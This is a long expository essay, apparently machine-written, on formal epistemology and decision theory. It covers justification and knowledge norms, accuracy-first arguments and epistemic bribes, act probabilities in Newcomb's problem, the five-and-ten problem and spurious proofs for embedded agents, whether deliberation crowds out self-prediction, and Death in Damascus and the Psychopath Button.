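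Modern objective Bayesians have a similar problem when they try to say how strongly evidence supports a belief. Suppose all anyone knows about a factory is that it makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. Spreading belief evenly over the possible lengths gives a 50% chance that the next cube has sides under 1 cm. Spreading it evenly over the possible volumes, which go up to 8 cubic centimetres, gives a 12.5% chance. Indifference alone doesn't favour either answer. Some answers may still be better than others, and an evidentialist can condemn Dan's certainty without having a formula for assigning probabilities to the cubes.

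Coherentists also have trouble explaining what is wrong with some people whose beliefs are fully coherent. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, describes a consistent Nazi who counts as perfectly rational by the coherence test. His degrees of belief obey the probability axioms, and he learns only from propositions that other Nazis have vetted.

A belief that ignores the evidence can also make a choice irrational, even if the choice turns out well. In *Rationality*, Weatherson (2024) describes Coraline, who has read in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. Someone offers her a bet in which she wins $1 if the date is right and loses the number of dollars written on a slip of paper if it is wrong. She is convinced that the number is 10, although she saw a few minutes ago that it was a billion. If she is 99.9999% sure of the date (a figure invented for illustration),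 the bet is worth about $1 by her own beliefs, but about −$999 given what she saw on the slip. She accepts and wins the dollar. Weatherson calls the bet wildly irrational, though her belief about the battle was rational and true.

Derek Parfit would have disagreed about the bet. As Comesaña describes his view, a belief makes an act rational if it would give the agent a sufficient reason were it true, no matter how the agent came to hold it. By that test, Coraline acted rationally. Comesaña thinks that a fully rational act must be based on rational beliefs. This raises the question of what Coraline could rationally do, since declining what she takes to be a free dollar wouldn't make sense to her either. Comesaña accepts that nothing someone does on the basis of irrational beliefs will be fully rational, but he adds that Coraline got herself into this position and can get out of it by forming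 better beliefs. She could do that by looking at the slip again.

None of this requires beliefs to be true. Before Einstein, physicists had excellent evidence for their false belief that speeds combine by simple addition. Comesaña notes that, until recently, epistemologists would have rejected any theory that made this belief irrational.

### Knowledge and excuses

Timothy Williamson, the Oxford philosopher who described the consistent Nazi, rejects that assumption. He holds that knowledge is the basic norm for belief, so only beliefs that amount to knowledge are fully justified. A false belief may be partly justified if the evidence makes it probable, but never fully.

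Williamson argues from the purpose of beliefs. He suggests that animals have senses and memory because these give them knowledge to act on. An animal that believed nothing would avoid every error, but it would have no use for a mind. False beliefs don't serve the purpose either, even if they are coherent. He thinks it would be strange for evolution to spend resources on internal coherence.

Williamson's theory requires only an agent's evidence to be true. An agent's evidence is everything it knows, and its confidence in any other claim should equal the probability of that claim given the evidence. A walker who knows what the forecast was and is 90% confident of rain has made no mistake if the day stays dry. But if she misremembered the forecast, she has made a mistake, because something she treats as evidence is false.

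The usual objection is the *new evil demon* problem, which Madison, in *On justifications and excuses*, traces to papers by Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen in the early 1980s. A woman looks at her hands and believes that she has hands. Her twin has exactly the same experiences and belief, but is a brain in a vat whose experiences are produced by a demon. Most epistemologists judge that the two women are equally justified, which would mean that justification doesn't depend on truth.

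Williamson replies that this judgement confuses the believer with the belief. If someone promises to return a borrowed book and a thief steals it, she hasn't kept her promise, even though she did her best and nobody should blame her. Similarly, the deceived twin violates the norm of believing only what she knows, but she has an excellent excuse.

To explain why the excuse is so good, Williamson derives two further norms from the basic one. An agent should be *disposed* to believe only what it knows, and it should believe what someone with that disposition would believe. The twin may well have the disposition, if being in a vat counts as abnormal, and she believes what someone with it would believe in her place. She would then meet both derived norms but not the basic one. Williamson holds that philosophers who call her belief rational often mean only that a rational person would hold it.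 Littlejohn (2018) defends a similar view in *Objectivism and Subjectivism in Epistemology*. He argues that justification is conformity to norms, so anyone who accepts objective norms for belief should also accept that a belief's justification depends on its accuracy.

Many philosophers find "excused" too weak a word for the twin. People excuse a man who loses his temper because he is exhausted, but they still think he should have kept it. It is harder to say what the twin should have done instead, since with her experiences it would be bizarre to suspend judgement about whether she had hands. There is also a gap in Williamson's argument that someone who believes as a rational person would has only an excuse. He supports it with cases where a belief seems to meet that norm but is intuitively unjustified. In *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, Dykstra argues that the beliefs in those cases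 don't meet the norm once it is stated more carefully.

So far, the two sides could agree that the twin's belief is false and that there is nothing wrong with how she thinks. If the dispute went no further, it would only be about the word "justified".

### Acting on a false belief

Comesaña's main argument connects the dispute to choice. If someone acts rationally on the basis of a belief, it is rational for her to have that belief. People can act rationally on false beliefs, so some false beliefs are rational.

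His example is a woman who wants to meet a friend she can't contact. The friend has told her he will be at the cinema if it rains and in the park if it doesn't, and she believes him. The chance of rain is 90%. Meeting him is worth 9 to her, being alone in the park 8, and being alone at the cinema 1.

| | Rain, friend at the cinema (90%) | Dry, friend in the park (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the cinema | 9 | 1 |
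| Go to the park | 8 | 9 |

The cinema has an expected utility of 8.2 and the park 8.1, so she goes to the cinema. The table leaves out the possibility that it rains and he goes to the park anyway, because she takes him at his word, but that is what happens. Comesaña thinks her choice was as rational as it would have been if he had kept his word, and most people who aren't already committed to a theory would probably agree.

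A knowledge-first theory gives a different result. If her friend does as he said, she knows his plan and the table is correct. If he doesn't, she knows only that he *told* her his plan. On a natural way of filling in Williamson's theory, she should then put the missing possibilities back and weight them by how reliable he is. If he is 99% reliable, the cinema still scores higher, by 8.136 to 8.108. If he is 90% reliable, the park scores higher, by 8.18 to 7.56.

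So with the 90% friend, she should go to the cinema if he will keep his word and to the park if he won't. But she has to calculate precisely because she can't tell which he will do. Comesaña also objects to the case where the friend keeps his word. The woman then counts his plan as part of her evidence and gives it a probability of 1, which looks overconfident because what he told her supported it only to 90%. A knowledge-first philosopher could reply that she doesn't know his plan unless her grounds guarantee it, but then people would know very little about anything they hadn't seen for themselves.

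Williamson concedes that an agent can't always tell whether it is complying with the knowledge norm, but he thinks this is true of every norm worth having. People can also be wrong about what their evidence is or what it supports, so an evidentialist can't promise guidance that works in every situation either. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that a rational agent can always tell what rationality requires. It does less to explain why the woman's choice should depend on what her friend does after she has set off.

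### Closeness to the truth as the aim

Accuracy-first philosophers want to keep the link between rationality and truth without calling the woman at the cinema irrational. They say that the point of having beliefs is to be close to the truth, and that following norms such as coherence is a good way to achieve this.

The usual measure of how close beliefs are to the truth is the *Brier score*, a penalty first used for weather forecasts. It is the sum of the squared distances of each probability from 1 (if the claim is true) or 0 (if it is false). A perfect score is 0.

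Suppose an incoherent forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 and no rain a probability of 0.4. Compare her with a colleague who gives them 0.7 and 0.3:

| Rain, no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 | 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20 | 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 | 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 |

The colleague is closer to the truth in both cases, so the first forecaster can work out, without looking out of the window, that her beliefs are less accurate than they could be. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved, for a whole family of accuracy measures, that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. The argument resembles a Dutch book, but the loss is in accuracy rather than money, so it also applies to people who never bet.

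Coherent beliefs have no such rival under the Brier score. The reason is that a coherent agent always expects its own probabilities to get the lowest penalty. If the colleague is 70% sure of rain and considers giving it a probability of *x* instead, the penalty she expects on that one claim is

0.7 × (1 − *x*)² + 0.3 × *x*² = *x*² − 1.4*x* + 0.7

which is lowest when *x* is 0.7. If some other set of probabilities had a lower penalty in every case, she would have to expect a lower penalty from it, and she doesn't.

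Someone who is certain of rain on a dry day also passes this test. He gets a penalty of 2, the worst possible, but he would have scored perfectly if it had rained, so no other beliefs would score better than his in both cases. Although the argument starts from accuracy, it establishes only that rational beliefs must be coherent.

Deriving further requirements of rationality takes stronger assumptions about how to pursue accuracy. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, describe how the philosopher Richard Pettigrew uses such assumptions to argue for deferring to known chances, for the standard learning rule and for the principle of indifference. For example, suppose a cautious agent has no evidence about the weather and wants to keep its worst possible penalty for inaccuracy as low as possible. If it gives rain and no rain 0.5 each, its penalty is 0.5 whatever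 happens. If it gives them 0.7 and 0.3, its penalty could be as high as 0.98. The agent should therefore spread its belief evenly, but only if that much caution is reasonable, which a coherentist can deny.

### Emily and the imps

Joyce's argument assumes that the forecaster's beliefs do not affect the weather. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves published a case in which beliefs do affect what is true, and Konek and Levinstein describe it as follows.

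Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If Emily believes to degree *x* that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten has a 1 − 0.5*x* chance of coming out to play in a minute. She also has to form a belief about whether each of them will come out.

If she believes her eyes, *x* is 1, and each child has a 50% chance of coming out. The best she can do is to give each one a probability of 0.5, which costs her 0.25 per child and 2.5 in total. If she can somehow convince herself that the grass is empty, *x* is 0, and all ten children are certain to come out. She can then be certain of it too, so her only penalty is 1, for denying the child in front of her. When she matches her other beliefs to the chances, her expected penalty is

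(1 − *x*)² + 10 × (*x*/2) × (1 − *x*/2) = 1 + 3*x* − 1.5*x*²

The penalty rises steadily from 1 when *x* is 0 to 2.5 when *x* is 1. If there were four children in the summerhouse, every value of *x* would give the same penalty, and if there were fewer than four, she would do best to believe what she sees.

Few beliefs seem more irrational than that there is no child when one is standing in plain view. But if norms are binding because following them leads to accuracy, Emily seems to have good reason to take what Konek and Levinstein call an "epistemic bribe" and accept this one false belief in order to be more accurate overall. Greaves concluded that rationality can't just be the pursuit of accuracy.

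Konek and Levinstein defend the accuracy-first view by distinguishing a state of belief from the act of adopting it. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man buys groceries from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If he buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in her notes. Acts are like the man's shopping, in that they are good if they change the world in the way the agent wants. Beliefs are like the detective's notes. They are good if they match the world, and changing the world does not make them any better.

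Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. She still has evidence that there is a child on the grass, and she sees that being certain of all eleven children would fit the world better than her present beliefs. She also knows that switching to that view would make the ten children less likely to come out. Taking the bribe was therefore the best *act* for someone who wants only accuracy, but it put her in an irrational *state*. Konek and Levinstein hold that rational belief is about states.

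This defence gets the right answer about Emily, but it gives up part of the accuracy-first view's appeal, which was that it treated a norm of belief like any other good advice, as a means to an end. If Emily should turn down the best means to accuracy, then accuracy is a standard for judging her beliefs rather than a goal for her to pursue. The defence also needs her to rely on the known chances when she estimates how accurate a set of beliefs is, even if her own probabilities differ from them. Konek and Levinstein admit that this principle isn't fully general, since one could design a case that rewards her for being wrong about the chances.

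Another of Greaves's cases is harder to settle by asking which belief fits the world. Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of making it equals his confidence that he will. If he is 90% sure, for example, his chance is 90%. Since his belief always matches his chance, every degree of confidence is equally good by Konek and Levinstein's standard. If he chose his confidence as an act, purely to be accurate, he would do equally well to be certain of success or certain of falling. Alice is hoping for a promotion, but her boss dislikes confident people, so her chance is 100% minus her degree of belief that she will get the job. If she is 80% sure, her chance is 20%, and if she lowers her confidence to 20%, her chance rises to 80%. Her belief matches her chance only at 50%.

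## How probabilities for one's own choice enter a decision

Bob's chance of clearing the chasm depended on how confident he was that he would clear it. An agent can also have beliefs about which act it will choose. Someone looking at Newcomb's two boxes may be 90% sure that she will take only box B. Such an *act probability* can be wrong, and whether the error affects the choice depends on the decision rule and the problem.

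### Act probabilities in the two rules

CDT weights each state by P(s), the agent's probability for that state. If the agent thinks that its acts are correlated with the state, this probability depends on what it expects to do:

P(s) = sum over acts *b* of P(b) × P(s | b)

Substituting this into the CDT formula gives:

CDT value of *a* = sum over states *s* of [sum over acts *b* of P(b) × P(s | b)] × U(a, s)

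Here *b* ranges over every act the agent might perform, so the value of one act depends on the probabilities of all of them. The walker with the umbrella can ignore those probabilities because her choice is not evidence about the rain, so P(s | b) is the same for both acts.

They don't drop out in Newcomb's problem. Let *q* be the agent's probability that it will take only box B. It trusts the predictor to be right 99% of the time whichever act it performs, so

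P(full) = 0.99 × *q* + 0.01 × (1 − *q*) = 0.01 + 0.98*q*

If *q* is 0.9, the agent assigns a probability of 0.892 to box B being full. It therefore values box B alone at $892,000 and both boxes at $893,000, so it takes both. But the predictor foresees this 99% of the time, so an agent that reliably takes both boxes finds box B full only 1% of the time. Its true expected payoff is $11,000, the same figure that EDT gives for taking both.

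| Probability of taking one box | P(full) | CDT value of box B only | CDT value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.108 | $108,000 | $109,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.892 | $892,000 | $893,000 |
| 1 | 0.990 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

The agent takes both boxes in every row and really averages $11,000, but only the top row forecasts this correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a CDT agent's probability of one-boxing should be close to zero, because anyone who can follow the argument for taking both boxes can see that it will do so. An agent that takes this advice has better beliefs but makes the same choice. (The error could still cost it money elsewhere. If someone offered it $500,000 for its place in the game, an agent with *q* at 0.9 would refuse.)

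The ranking stays the same because taking both boxes adds $1,000 whether box B is full or empty. In problems where the difference in payoff between two acts depends on the state, the agent's probabilities for its own acts can change which act CDT recommends.

EDT uses P(s | a) instead. For box B alone this is

P(full | one-box) = P(full and one-box) / P(one-box) = 0.99*q* / *q* = 0.99

and the *q* cancels. An agent that is 90% sure it will take one box divides 0.891 by 0.9. An agent that gives this only one chance in a thousand divides 0.00099 by 0.001. Both get 0.99, compare $990,000 with $11,000, and take one box. The second agent was badly wrong about itself, but the mistake affected neither its choice nor its forecast of what each act would bring. EDT has no such protection against mistakes about the predictor. If the agent wrongly thought that she guessed at random, it would take both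 boxes.

### Acts with probability zero

The cancellation fails when *q* is zero, because P(full | one-box) becomes 0/0. The agent's other beliefs don't determine this probability either, since they require only that P(full | one-box) × 0 = 0, which is true for any value. So a coherent agent that is certain it will take both boxes may believe anything about what it would find if it took only one.

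Yudkowsky and Soares handle this by leaving acts with probability zero out of the EDT ranking. An agent that is certain it will take both boxes then has only that act to rank, so it takes both. An agent that is certain it will take one box takes one for the same reason. Both agents predict their own choice correctly, but the one-boxer averages $979,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with noting in 1977 that extreme priors can make an EDT agent do anything, whatever it knows about the world. They suggest that Richard Jeffrey's and Ellery Eells's well-known revisions of EDT, which take both boxes, can be understood as ways of pushing the probability of one-boxing to zero.

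Filling in a number instead of leaving the act out doesn't solve the problem, because the choice then depends on which number the agent happens to fill in. Suppose an agent is certain that it will take one box and values doing so at $990,000. If it fills in 1 for P(full | two-box), taking both boxes looks worth $1,001,000, so it takes both, even though it was certain it would take one. If it fills in 0, taking both looks worth $1,000, so it takes one.

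CDT avoids this problem because it doesn't condition on the act. An act with probability zero contributes nothing to P(full), and the agent uses its causal beliefs to work out what each act would lead to.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also go wrong in this way when there is no predictor and the right choice is obvious. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets.

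Suppose the agent follows EDT and is certain that it will take the $5. Taking the $10 has probability zero, so its expected utility is undefined. If the agent leaves that act out of the comparison, or assumes that taking the $10 would yield nothing, it takes the $5.

The agent was certain that it would take the $5 and end up with $5, and it was right about both. Its beliefs were coherent, and it picked the act that its rule ranked first. Yet it got $5 less than it could have. The usual measures of accuracy don't count its belief that taking the $10 would bring nothing as an error, because they compare beliefs with what actually happens, and the agent never takes the $10. The agent lacked a sensible view of what *would* happen if it did something else, and beliefs can be accurate about everything that does happen without including such a view.

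An agent might become certain of its own choice by knowing itself well. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. Under a sufficiently accurate description of that world, every act the agent won't perform has probability zero. Demski and Garrabrant add that an ideal Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so if it knows its own source code, it should know what it will do.

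They also describe a program that makes the same mistake using proofs instead of probabilities. The program searches for proofs about how much money each act brings. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 bill brings more than taking the $10 bill, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let C be the claim "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". In the program's logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false.

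1. Suppose there is a proof of C. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the $5.
2. The program then gets $5, so the first half of C is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. Therefore, if C is provable, C is true. The program can prove this much by going through the same steps.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that if one can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", one can prove C itself.
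5. So there is a proof of C, and the program finds it and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid and C is true, but the program should have taken the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Giving the program more time to think doesn't help. A program that acts on the shortest proof it can find about the two acts takes the $10 here, but when the payoffs are harder to work out, the shortest proof may be spurious.

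People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may have an odd idea of what taking the $5 would involve, such as having gone blind, but she still gets the $10. Demski and Garrabrant present the case as a sign that nobody can yet say precisely how people avoid the problem.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to keep the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. If it assigns a 1% probability to taking the $10, and knows that it keeps whatever it takes, then P($10 | takes the $10) is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. It therefore expects more from taking the $10, and does so.

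This works only if the agent has sensible views about why it might act unexpectedly. In an example from both papers, the agent would do so only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the right path leads to $10 and the left path to $5. The agent thinks it will go right only if a cosmic ray hits it, in which case it will need $100 of repairs whichever path it takes. It therefore expects to lose $90 if it goes right, so if it follows EDT, it goes left. Its beliefs are accurate, since undamaged agents like it always go left. But they go left because they reason this way, and an undamaged agent would get $5 more by going right. A CDT agent would go right, because the path doesn't cause the damage, so it uses the same tiny chance of a cosmic ray to calculate the expected value of each path.

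A more active repair is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent occasionally acts at random to see what happens. After enough similar choices, it learns that the $10 bill is worth $10. But an agent that takes the $5 on 1% of occasions loses an average of 5 cents per choice by experimenting. The agent also must not be able to tell when it is about to experiment, or it might treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

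Even then, an act done at random may have different results from the same act done as a matter of course. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants somebody who wouldn't steal. She can't foresee a random theft and may forgive it as a one-off, so the agent correctly learns from its experiments that it benefits from random thefts. But it would be wrong to expect the same of deliberate theft, because if it stole whenever it had the chance, she would see that in the code and wouldn't hire it.

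A more mathematical proposal uses a *conditional oracle*, an imaginary device that identifies which of two acts makes success more likely, even if one has probability zero. Its answers must be the limit of the correct answers in very similar situations where every act has positive probability. In the five-and-ten problem, taking the $10 pays more in all of those situations, so an EDT agent with such an oracle takes the $10 without having to experiment.

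The method can fail when choices come in sequence. Suppose an agent first chooses whether to stop with nothing or go on, and if it goes on, it chooses between payoffs of ½ and 1. In one stable solution, the agent always goes on and then always takes ½. In the similar situations that the oracle relies on, the agent is slightly more likely to stop at the first stage if it would choose 1 at the second. It therefore associates choosing 1 with getting nothing, even though in the solution itself it never stops at the first stage.

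One could also treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios, as Hájek prefers to do in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. An agent can then be certain that it will take the $5 and still believe that, given that it takes the $10, it will get $10. But an agent that believes it will get nothing, given that it takes the $10, is just as coherent. To fault that agent, one has to require agents to have correct views about acts they will never perform.

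### Can a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

Some philosophers think that an agent can't sensibly assign probabilities to its own options while it is deciding among them. Spohn defended this view in 1977, and Isaac Levi later gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". The view applies only to the choice at hand. A diner choosing between red and white wine may still predict what she will order next week, and her friends may predict what she will order tonight.

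The view draws on a real difference between deciding and predicting. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) points out that both give a person a view of her future, but she bases a decision on her reasons for acting and a prediction on evidence. The paper describes a hypothetical volunteer in a psychology experiment with a brain chip that lets scientists control her thoughts. When they tell her that they plan to send her for a walk at lunchtime, she predicts that she will go, but she hasn't decided to.

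In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz separates two versions of the claim. The weak thesis is that an agent doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1 while it is choosing among them. The strong thesis is that it doesn't give them any probabilities at all. The weak thesis is enough to rule out the agent that was certain it would take the $5.

Spohn's main argument for the strong thesis relies on measuring beliefs by bets, as Ramsey did. A person's *betting rate* is the highest share of the prize that she would pay for a bet. Now suppose that red wine is worth 10 to the diner and white wine 12, and offer her bets on her ordering red, in the same units:

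- A bet that costs 97 and pays 100 brings her a net gain of 3 if she wins. Red wine with this bet is worth 13, so she accepts the bet and orders red.
- A bet that costs 3 and pays 4 brings a net gain of 1. Red wine with this bet is worth only 11, so she declines and orders white.

She will pay 97% of the prize for one bet but won't pay 75% for the other. Her willingness to bet depends on how much she would gain, so no single probability fits it. If probabilities are betting rates, she has no probability for ordering red.

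Levi (2007) reaches a similar result with a different argument in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Suppose the diner is offered a bet that she will order white, the wine she prefers. She controls whether she wins, so she can profit at any price below the full prize. Her fair betting rate is therefore 100%, and if that is her probability, she is certain that she will order white. But by the weak thesis, red is then no longer one of her options. The same would happen in every decision, so rules of rational choice, which are supposed to rule out some of an agent's options, would have nothing to rule out. To avoid this, Levi concludes that agents shouldn't have probabilities for their options.

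Hájek replies that probabilities aren't betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he might lie awake until 5 a.m. worrying. Similarly, a bet on red wine changes what ordering red is worth to the diner. There was still some probability that she would order red before anyone offered the bet, but the bet is a poor guide to it.

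He also questions whether an agent who chooses rationally must be certain of her choice. The diner may be sure that she will order whichever wine is best without having worked out which that is. Even when she is certain that she will order white, she is still able to order red.

Levi accepts that his argument depends on equating probabilities with betting rates. He also says that an agent could coherently have act probabilities that played no part in its expected utilities. But he thinks probabilities are useful because agents can calculate expected utilities with them, so these act probabilities would be a "useless epiphenomenon". Spohn likewise argued that an agent chooses the act it likes best, however probable that act is. Hájek, by contrast, thinks probabilities mainly serve to express uncertainty, and the diner is uncertain about what she will order.

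Hájek's position is the more convincing one. While the diner is still deciding, she can judge that she is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and that either is more likely than ordering a shot of petrol. If she can't choose between two equally good wines and decides to flip a fair coin, she should think she has a 50% chance of ordering each. Suppose that this morning she gave ordering red wine a probability of 50%. According to the strong thesis, she must lose that probability when she starts deliberating and form a new one when she has decided. It is hard to see what she could have learned at the start of dinner that would make her lose the first one.

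Rabinowicz suggests a milder version of the thesis that avoids this difficulty. The mind may have one part that assesses the facts and another that makes choices. The diner keeps her probability for ordering red, but the part of her that chooses doesn't use it.

There is more agreement about this milder claim. In a reply to Hájek, Vavova describes the thesis as saying that it isn't rational for a deliberating agent to consider evidence about what she is likely to do. That is compatible with her having an act probability. James Joyce, who proved the accuracy theorem in 1998, accepts something close to the milder claim. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), he agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. He thinks it is enough to keep an act's probability out of the calculation of its expected utility, without banning act probabilities altogether. The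 philosophers Liu and Price argue that Joyce's own position on what deliberating agents may ignore amounts to Levi's thesis.

Joyce's condition is hard to apply to Newcomb's problem. The only probability in the CDT formula is P(full), and an agent could assign it without considering what it will do. But if the agent also has an act probability *q* and trusts the predictor, coherence requires P(full) to match *q*. For example, if *q* is 0.9, P(full) must be 0.892. Hájek concludes that when acts and states are correlated, CDT agents need act probabilities, because they couldn't have probabilities for the states without them.

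An agent may even commit itself to an act probability without noticing. Rabinowicz shows that if it has definite probabilities for the consequences given each act, and for the acts given each consequence, these fix how likely each act is. Suppose an agent hears that Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time and applies this in both directions. It believes that 99% of people who take one box find box B full, and that 99% of people whose box is full take one box. It makes the matching assumptions about people who take both boxes and people whose box is empty. Then

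- P(full) = 0.01 + 0.98 × P(one-box)
- P(one-box) = 0.01 + 0.98 × P(full)

The only solution is 50% for both. So the agent has committed itself to being 50% likely to take one box, although any agent that reliably follows EDT or CDT in this problem will make the same choice nearly every time.

### What follows if Levi is right

Levi thinks his thesis undermines Newcomb's problem itself. On his reading, the predictor's record gives the probability that the agent will take one box given that the predictor has predicted it. To work out the probability of the prediction given the choice, the agent also needs a probability for each prediction. Together with the predictor's record, those probabilities determine how likely the agent is to make each choice. If agents can't use probabilities for their own choices while deliberating, Levi says, Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem and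 gives no reason to prefer CDT to its rivals.

His view also rules out Jeffrey's original version of EDT, because it assigns probabilities to acts as well as to everything else. The theory that remains uses the probabilities of consequences given acts but assigns no probabilities to the acts themselves. Rabinowicz agrees that a more cautious EDT could take this form. A defender of CDT could reply that the case for taking both boxes doesn't need act probabilities, since taking both brings $1,000 more whatever the predictor has done.

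If Levi is right, deliberating agents can't sensibly rely on beliefs about their current choice, so it makes no sense to fault such beliefs for being inaccurate. The CDT agent would no longer expect $893,000, because it would have no *q* to calculate with. The distinction between choosing optimally by one's own beliefs and having accurate beliefs would still apply to other beliefs, such as the mistaken belief of the man with the petrol.

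The weak thesis would also change how we judge the agent that was certain to take the $5. Under that thesis, the agent had only one option, so it didn't make a choice, and no standard of rational choice can fault it. But it still ends up with $5 when $10 was available, and whoever built it would want to fix it.

Hájek points out that the ban on act probabilities also rules out some other probabilities. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he gives to her worrying is also a probability that he will go to Iraq, so he can't have either. For the same reason, an agent facing Newcomb's boxes couldn't have a probability for box B being full, because a probability of 0.892, for example, would commit it to a *q* of 0.9. The agent could still take both boxes, but it couldn't calculate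 how much it expected to win. An observer could calculate the agent's true expected payoff, since the thesis lets other people predict the agent's choice.

Game theorists would have to change some of their assumptions too. They often assume that each player believes everyone, including herself, is rational. If Ana believes that she is rational and can work out which choice is rational for her, she is certain of what she will do, contrary to the weak thesis. Rabinowicz suggests assuming only that each player believes the *others* are rational, which he thinks is enough for many games with a single round of choices. He is less sure how to replace another common assumption, that the players share a prior over everything they might do, because such a prior gives each player a probability for her own acts. Robert Aumann relied on this assumption in 1987 to show that rational players reach a *correlated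 equilibrium*, in which each player does best by following a signal, as drivers do at a traffic light.

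## Choices that contradict the belief they were based on

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent can be badly wrong about what it will do and still make the same choice it would have made with an accurate forecast. In other problems, whichever act the agent expects to choose, CDT ranks a different act first. If the agent then chooses that act, its choice is optimal given its forecast but makes the forecast false.

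### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the best-known case in 1978. Armendt (2019) quotes their story in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel and flees to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew he was due to find him in Aleppo.

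Now suppose the man knows how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead using reliable predictions of where people will be. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in.

Say that the predictions are right 99% of the time, and that surviving is worth 10 to the man and dying 0. Let *q* be his probability of going to Aleppo. As with Newcomb's predictor, his forecast of his own choice fixes his opinion about the prediction:

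P(book names Aleppo) = 0.01 + 0.98*q*

He survives in either city if the book names the other one, so the CDT values are

- Go to Aleppo: 10 × (0.99 − 0.98*q*) = 9.9 − 9.8*q*
- Stay in Damascus: 10 × (0.01 + 0.98*q*) = 0.1 + 9.8*q*

Aleppo scores higher exactly when *q* is below one half. If the man is 90% sure that he will stay in Damascus, he values Aleppo at 8.92 and Damascus at 1.08, so he goes to buy the camel. On the way, he notices that he is leaving, and once he is 90% sure that he will go to Aleppo, the two values swap and he should stay. Only a forecast of one half gives him no reason to change his mind, because both cities then score 5.

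None of these values accurately predicts how he will do. If the book is right about him 99% of the time, his true expected payoff is 0.1 wherever he goes. EDT assigns that value to both cities, so an EDT agent is realistic about its chances and indifferent between the cities from the start.

### The Psychopath Button

The man in Damascus faces a symmetrical problem, in which neither city seems the more sensible choice. In 2007, Andy Egan published cases in which one option does seem more sensible. In the best known, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live alongside them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) describes how such cases led some philosophers to modify CDT and others to reject it.

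Some invented figures show how the case works. Pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks that 90% of people who press are psychopaths, compared with 1% of people who don't. Let *p* be his probability of pressing. Then

P(psychopath) = 0.9*p* + 0.01 × (1 − *p*) = 0.01 + 0.89*p*

CDT value of pressing = 10 − 110 × P(psychopath) = 8.9 − 97.9*p*

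This is above zero when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9.1%.

| Probability of pressing | P(psychopath) | CDT value of pressing | CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 8.9 | Press |
| 1% | 1.9% | 7.9 | Press |
| 1/11 | 9.1% | 0 | Either |
| 50% | 45.5% | −40.1 | Don't press |
| 100% | 90% | −89 | Don't press |

So the agent most confident that it won't press the button does press it. By Paul's figures, people who press get an average of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. EDT assigns pressing that value for any nonzero *p*, so an EDT agent doesn't press.

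### Whether to blame the rule, the belief or the timing

Egan thought it plainly irrational to press the button, because nobody should choose an option that they confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. He blamed CDT for holding fixed the agent's initial opinion about what causes what. Paul starts out thinking he is not a psychopath, so under CDT he should press, even though pressing would overturn that opinion.

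Armendt replies that CDT uses an agent's current beliefs, not the agent's initial ones. He discusses Egan's companion case, in which a brain lesion makes people both attempt murder and miss, but his reply also applies to Paul's case. While Paul is 99% sure that he won't press, he doesn't expect pressing to kill him. He comes to expect that only after noticing that he is about to press, and by then CDT recommends not pressing. Egan's charge combines the advice Paul got at one moment with the beliefs he held at a later one. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* similarly objects that Egan judges the act under a description of the situation that is inconsistent with the one CDT uses. It concedes, though, that CDT can recommend an act that looks wrong as soon as the agent has decided on it, which is awkward for anyone who must form an intention and then carry it out.

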